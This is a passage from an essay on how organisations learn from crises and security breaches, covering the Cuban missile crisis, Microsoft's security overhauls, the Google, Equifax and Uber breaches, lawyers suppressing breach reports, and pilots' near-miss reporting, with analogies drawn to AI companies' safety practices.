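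The group was less open-minded about whether to use force at all. McCauley, whose analysis Esser summarises, divided the crisis into two decisions. The advisers first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then carefully considered what form it should take. An AI company could make the same mistake by thoroughly debating how to release a model without asking whether to release it.

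Secrecy gave the group time to change its mind. Kennedy and many of his advisers had leaned towards an air strike on the first day. If the news had broken then, they would have faced pressure to act before they had settled on a blockade. The Soviet Union could also have hidden the missiles or issued public threats. Kennedy kept up his public appearances to avoid making reporters suspicious.

But secrecy also limited who could question the group's assumptions. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Qureshi (2026) argues that the advisers wrongly saw the missiles as part of a Soviet plot against West Berlin, and that the Soviets were responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba.

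Historians still disagree about Soviet motives, but Qureshi's other objection is harder to answer. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, favoured a peaceful settlement without a blockade, and the White House smeared him as an appeaser. Stevenson had been free to speak, but anyone who saw this had a reason to keep quiet next time.

The leaders also did not fully control events during the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara clashed with navy commanders over where and how to run the blockade. At the height of the crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Cuba. 't Hart and colleagues attribute the shootdown to improvisation by local commanders.

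President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the tapes later changed the accepted account of the crisis. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, presents him as a consistent voice for restraint, but on the tapes he is often among the more aggressive advisers. On October 27, the president was more willing than most of the group to trade the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

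That evening, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Only some members of ExCom knew about this assurance. The peaceful outcome therefore depended partly on the president's willingness to bypass his advisers, as well as on the quality of their debate. Central control probably made the world safer in this case, but it would have made the world more dangerous under a president more eager to attack.

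Keeping the bargain secret protected Kennedy from criticism at home and from allies who might have felt betrayed. It also left the public and many later officials believing for decades that American firmness alone had made the Soviet Union back down. An AI company that conceals how it escaped a disaster could likewise lead other developers to copy the wrong part of what it did.

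## What companies changed after major security breaches

A company that finds intruders in its computers may take years to repair its security, while governments usually get through an international crisis in days or weeks. Outsiders can follow what the company spends, which rules it changes and whether intruders get in again. Microsoft has overhauled its security twice, starting in 2002 and in 2023, so its record also shows how long the effects of an overhaul last. Google and Equifax each rebuilt their security after a major breach, but the two breaches had little in common.

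### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001, Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's software. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anyone's help. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms made some customers reconsider using the company's web server. The timing was bad for Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, because his new .NET strategy called for customers to do more of their business through Microsoft's internet services.

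On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates emailed all Microsoft staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He told them that if they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they should fix the problem. The Register printed the memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and scoffed at one of Gates's examples of good work, a change to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had made only after years of embarrassment. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance of success because it came from the top executive.

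Microsoft then ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to stop all development. According to Microsoft (2003), they spent 10 weeks on training, testing and searching the existing code for flaws. They learned threat modelling, in which a team lists what an attacker might want from a piece of software and every route to it, then checks that something blocks each route. They found half of the bugs through this exercise. The team building Windows Server 2003 also turned off or restricted more than 20 services that had run automatically, often without the customer knowing.

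Howard describes a smaller halt at Microsoft in late 2001, when the .NET team paused its work to train and look for security bugs. So when Gates wanted the whole Windows division to stop, some people at the company already had recent experience of doing this.

Microsoft turned these emergency measures into a permanent process called the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it worked. A central security team gave each product team an adviser at the start of a project. Two to six months before the software was complete, the central team reviewed it independently of the people who had built it. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to fix both the flaws and whatever had caused them. Microsoft made the process compulsory for most software that connects to a network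 or handles sensitive information.

Some authority at Microsoft moved to the top, as threat rigidity predicts, but the central team stayed small and the product teams remained responsible for securing their own code. Unlike the newspapers that Clark Gilbert studied, Microsoft changed its working methods. It also became more open about them, publishing the book it had used to train its engineers so that other companies, including competitors, could use it. From 2005 it invited outside researchers to a conference where they could question the executives and engineers behind its products.

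### What happened to the number of flaws

Microsoft's count about a year after Windows Server 2003 went on sale showed very large improvements. Its later count, which covered two and a half years, showed a smaller improvement. Computerworld reported the company's figures for Windows Vista, which Microsoft developed for personal computers under the new process.

| Product | What Microsoft counted | Before | After | Change |
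|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | Serious security bulletins in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 | −78% |
| The same two products | Vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years | 84 | 49 | −42% |
| SQL Server 2000 | Bulletins in the 15 months before and after a major update | 13 | 3 | −77% |
| Exchange 2000 | Bulletins in the 21 months before and after a major update | 7 | 1 | −86% |
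| Windows XP and Windows Vista | Vulnerabilities in the first year | 129 | 66 | −49% |

A bulletin can announce several flaws, so a company could issue fewer bulletins without having fewer flaws. The SQL Server and Exchange figures have another weakness, because researchers may have found the easiest flaws in those products before the updates came out.

Vista's figures may look good partly because businesses were slow to adopt it, which gave people less reason to search it for flaws. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Computerworld that bug counts mattered less than what attackers targeted and how hard it was for customers to install fixes. He still considered Vista a major improvement on XP. But at the end of Vista's first year, Microsoft had yet to fix 45% of its known flaws, compared with 42% for XP at the same point.

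The total number of bulletins the company issued also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. Worms continued to appear after the memo, but Microsoft (2005) reported that recovery took 38 days after the Blaster worm and only five after a later one called Sasser. Lipner and Howard, who helped design the process, thought it was too early to claim conclusively that it worked. The overhaul probably made Microsoft's software safer, but a fall in flaws of around 40% to 50% is more believable than the early figures of nearly 80%.

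### The theft of government email

The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how a Chinese hacking group broke into Microsoft customers' email in May and June 2023. When someone signs in, Microsoft's system issues a digital token, and the mail service accepts the token if it was signed with the right secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The group used a stolen key to read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

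The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government accounts too.

The key still worked because of how Microsoft had responded to an earlier scare. Staff replaced these keys by hand, and in 2021 this manual process contributed to a major outage of the company's cloud services. Microsoft then stopped replacing the keys altogether, although it hadn't yet built an automatic system to do it and had no alarm for keys that were too old. Stopping made another outage less likely, but it left a seven-year-old key in service for a thief to use.

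The State Department, rather than Microsoft, noticed the theft, using a detailed log that was available only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Microsoft's investigators then pursued 46 theories of how the group had got the key, but nine months later they still didn't know. The company also left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for six months.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". It said the company had drifted away from Gates's 2002 memo, and recommended that the chief executive and directors take direct charge of a public plan with deadlines. It also recommended that they consider giving security work priority over new features until security had improved substantially.

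### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its second overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, five months before the Board published its findings. In *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, Uren (2026) calls the early version lacklustre and thinks the company took security seriously only after the Board criticised it. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave employees almost the same instruction that Gates had given 22 years earlier: if they faced a trade-off between security and another priority, "Do security."

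Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work on security full-time for 11 months. The company also appointed 14 deputy security chiefs. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft planned to isolate the systems that run its services, list the software on them, and give people only the access they needed.

Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that claim because the company didn't halt development of its main products the way it did in 2002. The claim is stronger if size is measured in labour. The 2002 halt took 11,000 engineers 10 weeks, or about 2,100 years of work, while the initiative took 34,000 engineers 11 months, or about 31,000 years, nearly 15 times as much. Unlike extra labour, though, a halt removes the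 pressure to finish a feature while someone is looking for its flaws.

Microsoft's progress has been slow by its own measures. In April 2025, five of its 28 engineering objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress, according to Claims Journal (2025). Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. The number with at least significant progress therefore rose from 16 to 18 in 15 months. If the list still had 28 objectives, 10 had not made significant progress.

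Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that sign-in methods resistant to phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) protected 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations. Staff had removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. Default settings kept 83% of the automated systems that build Microsoft's software from fetching code from unapproved sources.

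These figures mostly measure work done. An attacker needs only one gap, and if Microsoft had a million combinations of users and devices, 99.97% coverage would still leave 300 without this protection.

Attackers have continued to find gaps in Microsoft's security. In July 2025, three months after a progress report, Chinese groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to attack businesses and government agencies. In June 2026, Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers put malware in them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, attributes the breach to compromised credentials that nobody had changed. The 2023 theft also depended on an old credential that nobody had replaced. Schmidt, in *Microsofts Secure Future Initiative*, dismisses the whole programme as "security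 theater".

That verdict is too harsh given this evidence. Microsoft is one of the world's biggest targets, the SharePoint flaws affected software that customers ran on their own networks, and no one knows how many attacks the new defences stopped. But Microsoft hasn't published the figures needed to answer Schmidt, such as how long intruders stay inside its systems and how often it finds them before a customer does.

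### Why Microsoft needed a second overhaul

Part of the reason is that Microsoft's business changed. In 2002 it sold software that customers ran themselves, and the Security Development Lifecycle was designed to remove flaws before that software shipped. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, pointed out in the company's 2022 retrospective that cloud computing made it responsible for operating software securely as well as writing it. Reviewing software before release does little to prevent later operating mistakes, such as forgetting to replace a key.

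An AI company could make the same mistake by saving its safety tests for the weeks before a public release, when its own staff may already be using the model.

The shift to the cloud doesn't fully excuse Microsoft, though, because its competitors went through it too. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Google, Amazon and Oracle had each built sign-in systems with protections that Microsoft's lacked. Microsoft also had plenty of warning. The attacks on Google and others in 2009 and on the security company RSA in 2011 both targeted sign-in systems, and researchers have linked both to the group behind the 2023 theft.

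Commercial incentives also worked against security. *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) reports a former Microsoft engineer's claim that he warned the company about a serious flaw in 2017. Colleagues agreed that it was a huge problem but not that they needed to fix it quickly, and he says the company was afraid of losing government business. Russian hackers later used the flaw to break into US agencies, including the one responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. This is one man's account, but it resembles Uren's account of Charlie Bell, whom Microsoft hired from Amazon in 2021 to run security. According to Uren, long-serving managers complained that Bell's standards were too high.

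Gates had feared that customers would refuse to use his new services, but by the 2020s Microsoft had less reason to worry about this. Claims Journal found little evidence that major hacks had hurt Microsoft's revenue, and an analyst there suggested that the SharePoint attacks might help the company by pushing customers towards its cloud. Senator Ron Wyden complained that Microsoft was making billions of dollars from security services that protect people from flaws in its own products.

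Wyden later asked for a federal inquiry. His letter criticised the company for leaving customers exposed to a known attack unless they changed a default setting, SecurityWeek reported. Safe default settings had been a main principle of the 2002 overhaul.

Uren expects the second overhaul to fade as well. The Trump administration has disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, and in February 2026 Microsoft replaced Bell with an executive whom Nadella praised mainly for building and selling products. An announcement is weak evidence of a company's priorities, though, and Microsoft was still reporting progress on the initiative five months later. Even so, Uren's account of the earlier years fits the record well, since Microsoft moved fastest when someone it couldn't ignore was angry. Caution after a serious error also faded at the drug companies that Haunschild and colleagues studied.

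### Google tells the public and redesigns its access

In December 2009, Google discovered that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies. Google announced the attack on January 12, 2010, and said it would no longer censor its search results in China, even if that meant leaving the country.

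Google then began checking the user and the device each time someone asked for access, wherever they were working. Many companies instead treat anyone inside the office network as safe, so an intruder who gets onto one machine can often reach many others. Google also gave employees physical security keys, which, unlike passwords, can't be stolen through a fake website.

Google's new sign-in system would also have made the 2023 attack on Microsoft much harder. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject a token it never issued, even if the signature looks right. It also replaces keys automatically wherever possible and makes other tokens expire sooner, which gives a thief less time to use them.

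Google engineers Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer published the design of the new access system, called BeyondCorp, in 2014, and other companies copied it. Publishing was safe because knowing how the system's checks worked wasn't enough to pass them. Google also benefited commercially, since it later sold a version to customers. An AI company that cites security to justify withholding the design of its safeguards should be able to explain how knowing the design would help an attacker.

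The results were good but not perfect. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account to phishing since early 2017. But in 2025, hackers who specialised in tricking employees over the phone stole business contact details from one of its databases.

Google's openness about Aurora is also easy to explain, because foreign spies were to blame. It was slower to disclose a fault of its own, found in 2018, that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Google's response to Aurora also doesn't show how companies usually react to such an attack. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's review, Google was the only victim to confirm the attack and publicly blame China.

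### Equifax pays for what it had put off

In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus. They got in through a flaw in widely used web software. A fix had been available for two months, but Equifax hadn't applied it to the system they entered. A device that should have inspected the stolen data as it left wasn't working properly because Equifax had let its security certificate expire. When staff replaced the certificate in July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once. Investigators for the House Oversight Committee later called the breach entirely preventable.

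Equifax's chief executive left within three weeks of the company announcing its breach. Equifax hired a new security chief, Jamil Farshchi, who reported to the new chief executive, whereas the previous one had reported to the company's top lawyer. It also added a security measure to its bonus plan that could lower bonuses but not raise them. It planned to spend $1.25 billion on technology and security between 2018 and 2020, and it began moving its data to the cloud.

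After its breach, a frightened Equifax accepted more outside scrutiny, but regulators required some of it. In 2019 the company agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million with federal agencies and states, which also required an outside assessment of its security every two years. It later published annual security reports and the list of security controls it uses.

Equifax had reported no other breach on that scale by the end of 2024. But for about three weeks in 2022, it sent lenders wrong credit scores because of a coding error on an old server it was planning to replace. For fewer than 300,000 people, the score was off by at least 25 points, which can be enough to change the terms of a loan. A company can spend more than a billion dollars on security and still hurt its customers through another kind of failure, though this case doesn't show that the security work caused the error.

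### Spending before a breach and after one

Equifax would have saved a lot of money by fixing its systems earlier. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson tested whether this is generally true in a 2014 study of American health-care organisations, which must report large breaches by law. They compared proactive investments, made before a failure, with reactive ones, made after it.

Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which can estimate how factors such as early security spending change the rate of breaches over time. Proactive investment was associated with fewer failures and was more cost-effective than reactive investment, but it had a weaker effect when regulation had forced it.

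One explanation is that early spenders can choose what they need, while organisations that spend after a breach buy whatever would have stopped that breach. Another is that early spenders are better run. A hospital whose managers plan ahead will probably buy security tools early and also train its staff, apply software fixes and replace old computers, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the effect of good management. Organisations that spend after a breach may also have had worse problems to begin with.

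The result on regulation needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Organisations that spend voluntarily are probably keener to make the spending work. Forcing the others to spend may achieve less per dollar but still be worthwhile, since they might otherwise have spent nothing.

If early spending is better, security staff need a way to get money before anything has gone wrong, and many use fear to get it. In *Threat Rigidity in Cybersecurity*, Weeks (2017) warns that repeated alarms wear people out and damage the credibility of whoever raises them. He thinks a skilled professional can still use a threat to get important protections in place if the response is proportionate to the danger.

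### When a security fix slows down a hospital

Johnson also helped study what happens to patients after a hospital loses their data. When someone arrives with chest pain, staff should perform an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within about 10 minutes. They may first need to log in, find the patient's record and order the test. Every extra password or automatic log-out makes it harder for a thief to see the record, but can also delay a nurse.

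Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) combined the US government's list of hospital data breaches with public figures on the quality of care. Their data included 14,297 yearly observations of 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at hospitals that had a breach with the change at hospitals that didn't. For example, if the average wait for an electrocardiogram rose from eight minutes to 11 at hospitals with a breach, and from eight to nine at the others, the method would attribute two of the three extra minutes to the breach and its aftermath, because the other minute would probably have been added anyway.

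Choi and colleagues concluded that hospitals' efforts to fix their security after a breach were associated with slower care and worse outcomes. In the three years after a breach, the wait for an electrocardiogram rose by up to 2.7 minutes, and up to 36 more of every 10,000 heart-attack patients died within 30 days.

The researchers didn't observe those efforts, which weakens their explanation. They knew which hospitals had reported a breach, but not which ones had added passwords or shortened log-out times. A breach also brings lawsuits, investigations, bad publicity and sometimes new managers, any of which could distract hospital staff. Many of the breaches on the government's list involved lost laptops or paper records, and encrypting laptops, a natural response to losing one, shouldn't delay heart tests.

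The death rates are also hard to match to the breaches, because Medicare calculates a hospital's 30-day death rate from three years of patients at a time. The figure published soon after a breach therefore includes many people whom the hospital treated before it. The hospitals that report breaches aren't typical, either. Ge Bai and colleagues found in 2017 that large teaching hospitals were especially likely to have them. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap between two groups of hospitals, but its estimate will be off if one group was already getting worse faster than the other.

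An added delay of 2.7 minutes is plausible if staff have to take extra steps, but it seems too short to cause so many deaths by itself. It could reflect delays throughout a patient's treatment, or something else could have caused both the delay and the deaths.

Hospitals should still protect their computers. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay found that patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began were more likely to die there. (Ransomware locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays.) Hospitals should measure the delay that a security fix causes and look for one that causes less, such as letting nurses log in by tapping a badge.

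An AI company faces a similar trade-off after a theft. If it required researchers to get a manager's approval before reading the records of a model's activity, the records would be harder to steal, but a safety researcher who notices something strange on a Friday evening might have to wait until Monday to check it. Nobody publishes an equivalent of the hospital's waiting time, so the company should record how long its safety staff wait for access before and after the change.

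### The breaches that stay out of sight

All of this evidence comes from publicly disclosed breaches, which are not typical. The government's list of hospital breaches includes only those that affected at least 500 people. Microsoft, Google and Equifax are famous companies whose failures attracted attention from politicians and reporters, so they had unusually strong reasons to change and to publicize their changes.

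Discovering a breach depends partly on luck and money. The State Department detected the 2023 theft because it had paid for better logs and written its own rule for spotting odd behaviour in them. British victims of the same attack didn't have those logs, so investigators couldn't confirm when the intruders had got in. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore report more breaches even as it becomes safer, and a company that doesn't monitor its systems may appear to have had none.

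The bias can make fear look more useful than it is. Suppose 100 companies each suffer a serious breach, and 10 of the breaches become public. Eight of those 10 companies overhaul their security under pressure. If only nine of the other 90 do the same, the true rate is 17%, but a researcher who can see only the public cases will report 80%.

Thefts from AI companies may be even harder to study, because companies may not have to disclose them. An American company that loses customers' personal data usually has to notify them, but a stolen model doesn't contain customers' records. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if it leads to death or injury.

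## How fear of blame affects what organisations disclose

Suppose an engineer investigating a security breach writes to a colleague, "We knew about this hole in March and left it open." The message shows the company what went wrong and when, but it also helps anyone suing the company to prove it was careless. A manager who fears blame can therefore lower the risk of being blamed by making sure nobody writes messages like that, without fixing anything. The manager has the most reason to prevent records of the worst mistakes, which are also the records engineers could learn the most from.

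### Why lawyers run breach investigations

American law lets companies keep some records from their opponents in court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to communications with an expert the lawyer hires to help. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect. A company that hires its own investigators after a cyberattack will probably get neither protection, but it may get both if its lawyers hire them.

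*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects investigations, using 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how intruders got in. The first breaches that companies had to report mostly exposed personal data and led to expensive lawsuits, so insurers put lawyers in charge early. The practice then spread to ransomware attacks, even though these lead to fewer lawsuits. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

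Many investigators now depend on a few law firms for work. One investigator told the researchers that new case managers at his company learn to pay more attention to the lawyer than to the company that was attacked. A lawyer at a firm specialising in breaches said that investigators do whatever the lawyers tell them.

### The reports that nobody writes

In 2019 a hacker stole the data of 100 million Capital One customers. The bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which reported on how the attack happened, which defences had failed and what to fix. Customers sued and asked for the report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been much different without a lawsuit. The court noted that Mandiant already had a contract with the bank before the breach, and that the report had gone to technical staff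 and managers. Both facts probably made the investigation more useful, but they weakened the bank's legal position.

Many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 23 lawyers, who all said they didn't always encourage a written report. About half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer had reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in no more than a quarter afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list all the mistakes.

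Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One lawyer tells investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs" and to leave out their recommendations. If a report recommends nine repairs and the client makes only three, the client will look negligent after the next attack. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a server was vulnerable.

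Without a written report, a company's security staff may not learn enough to prevent another attack. Staff who heard the findings later leave the company, and those who remain can't show their managers that outside experts recommended the equipment they want. Some findings are also too long to pass on by word of mouth. One investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block.

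Lawyers also limit who hears the findings. Employees who knew the most about the company's systems often had to leave calls as soon as they had answered the lawyers' questions. This is a form of compartmentalisation meant to protect the company in court rather than to prevent theft.

The missing reports also distort the picture of why breaches happen. Several lawyers were less willing to ask for a report when the client's security had been very poor, and reports were more likely after attacks that got past strong defences. The surviving reports therefore include too many well-run companies that had bad luck. Insurers, who could compare hundreds of breaches and learn which defences work, almost never receive anything in writing.

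### The case for privilege

People investigating a failure may speak more freely if nobody can use their words against them. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024), all practising lawyers, argue that lawsuits and regulators are weakening legal privilege and exposing victims of cyberattacks to more risk. Their main example is the Securities and Exchange Commission's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that hackers had attacked.

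Lawyers also told Schwarcz and colleagues that early theories about a breach are often wrong. One chief executive immediately concluded that attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but time records later showed that the attack began before that machine was compromised. An email stating the first theory could still do damage in court years later. Some lawyers also said that investigators' recommendations were often stock lists designed to sell more services.

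Legal privilege protects what people said about the facts but not the facts themselves, so someone suing the company can often get the server logs and pay an expert to read them.

These are good reasons to protect rough drafts and early guesses, but weaker reasons to have no final report. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and that few of those lawsuits reach the stage where the other side can demand documents. They also suspect that some law firms exaggerate the risk to win business. Investigators also have a financial interest, since they may lose paid work when a lawyer cancels a report. The interviews can't show how common each practice is, or whether companies without reports suffer more breaches later.

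Schwarcz and colleagues propose legal protection for a company's response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer runs it. The company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing that protection. In return, it would have to disclose standard technical evidence. Under such a rule, an AI company could keep its engineers' frank discussion of a misbehaving model out of court, but would have to preserve the model's activity logs and hand them over.

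Outsiders with enough power over a company already get the information they need. A state insurance regulator told the researchers that insurers usually cooperate because the regulator can take away their licences. Credit card companies require a certified investigator after a breach involving card data, and they receive the findings. But many lawyers thought it wasn't worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which they considered either too short-staffed to prosecute or likely to punish companies whether or not they cooperated.

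### Uber pays its hackers

Uber hid a data breach from the FTC. In November 2016, two hackers told the company that they had broken into data it stored on Amazon's servers. They had taken information on about 57 million riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the agency 10 days before the hackers contacted the company.

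Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and treated the payment as a "bug bounty", a reward for researchers who report security flaws. According to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025), the hackers also had to sign nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected until a new chief executive made the breach public a year later and fired Sullivan.

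In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowingly concealing a serious crime (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*). Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025) reports that the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's proceedings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). He also argued that if the charge rested on withholding information, prosecutors had to prove that he had a duty to disclose it. A federal appeals court rejected his arguments in March 2025 and found that the bounty and the agreements did not make the hack legal after the fact. That November,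 the court refused to rehear the case and issued an amended opinion, written by McKeown (*USA v. Sullivan*, 2025). On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

It is still unclear whether Sullivan's conviction makes other security chiefs more honest. It gives them a strong reason not to lie to an agency that is investigating them. The jury convicted him for the cover-up, not for the breach itself, so an executive who reports a breach promptly has little to fear from this case.

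But a conviction for concealing a crime requires proof of what the person knew. An executive who fears prosecution could respond by telling regulators more, or by keeping fewer written records and asking fewer questions. The lawyers who were cancelling written reports before the verdict did so because of lawsuits alone.

The punishment also came nearly six years after the breach, and only after new management had revealed what happened. If executives expect a cover-up to stay hidden, a heavier sentence won't change their behaviour much. Protecting employees who report a cover-up might do more, because it would make discovery more likely.

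### Laws that force companies to tell

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state adopted a law requiring companies to notify people when a breach exposes their personal data. These laws usually require few details about how the breach happened, so a company can obey them and still disclose almost nothing that would help another company avoid the same attack.

An organisation can also choose when to disclose a problem. *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022) describes research by Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz, who found that companies announce breaches when other big news will distract people. They estimated that this timing cuts the median loss in a company's market value from $347 million to $85 million.

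*The unintended cost of data breach notification laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) suggests that requiring companies to disclose data breaches leads managers to hide other bad news. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could look for changes as each law came in. They found that the laws increased the risk of a sudden crash in a company's share price. They think this is because managers expect investors to overreact to a breach announcement, and hold back other bad news to avoid making things worse.

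Holding back bad news can cause a company's share price to crash, because the news tends to come out all together. Suppose a company has five pieces of bad news that would each lower its share price by 3%. If it releases them over a year, investors see five small falls. If it hides them until it no longer can, the price drops by about 14% at once.

The researchers inferred from share price movements that managers were hiding news, without seeing what the managers knew. Their explanation is more convincing because the effect was stronger at companies whose managers had more to gain from hiding news or were better able to hide it. But investors might also have started reacting more sharply to all bad news once breaches became public.

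*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that the laws lowered the cost of equity, the return investors demand for the risk of owning a company's shares. Ashraf and Sunder argue that managers reduced the company's exposure to cyberattacks because they knew they would have to disclose a breach. Both findings could be right, since the same law could make a company better defended in general and more likely to have a rare, sudden crash.

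It is harder to say whether the laws reduced breaches. Two studies compared companies before and after the laws took effect. One found a significant fall in breaches, while the other found no fall in their number or size and no lasting decrease in misuse of the stolen data. Part of the difficulty is that a notification law also makes breaches easier to count. If the actual number of breaches fell by a fifth while the share that became public rose by a quarter, the number of publicly known breaches would stay the same.

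A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents could make them disclose less about the near misses it doesn't cover.

### What pilots learned from near misses

Lawyers who cancel a report can stop a lesson from spreading, but fear of blame may also stop people from learning it at all. Michael Morris and Paul Moore tested this in 2000 by studying pilots who had narrowly avoided an accident.

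They expected pilots to learn most from imagining how they could have made the flight safer. For example, a pilot who nearly ran out of fuel might think, "If I had checked the weather, I would have carried more." A pilot who thinks "at least nobody was hurt" or "the controller should have warned me" has less to learn from.

Morris and Moore analysed reports of real incidents that experienced pilots had sent to a NASA database. Pilots who answered to supervisors in an organisation were less likely to describe what they could have done better, and they drew fewer lessons. The researchers then had college students operate a flight simulator and made some accountable to an organisation. Accountability again reduced self-critical thinking and learning.

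The real pilots differed in ways other than accountability. Those who work for an airline usually fly with a crew, so they more often have someone else to blame, and sometimes that person was at fault. The simulator experiment avoids this problem by assigning accountability at random. But the students in it had no careers to lose, so it can't show how large the effect is in a real job.

NASA's system already protects pilots from much of the risk of reporting, because NASA removes names from the reports and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Pilots who answered to an organisation were still less self-critical, which suggests that a regulator's promise may not be enough if people also fear their own bosses. Some of these pilots may also have thought about their mistakes but left them out of the report.

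Thinking about one's own mistakes has a drawback too, since it can lead people to choose remedies that are too narrow (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999, *Choosing remedies after accidents*). Many participants chose to correct human error after imagining how things could have gone differently, even in a setting where people didn't otherwise favour such remedies. An AI engineer who thinks "I should have read the log" may read logs more carefully, but the company may also need an automatic alarm.

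### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies became stricter with one another but kept the results from the public. On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake without serious harm, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

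The companies that ran nuclear plants feared that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees later described them as "hostages of each other". Before the end of 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other plants and spends around two weeks watching people work. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of the others. The industry's insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

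INPO doesn't publish its evaluations, so plant staff can be frank with inspectors who understand their work, with less fear that their words will appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Managers still have a reason to act, because the other companies and the insurer know the result.

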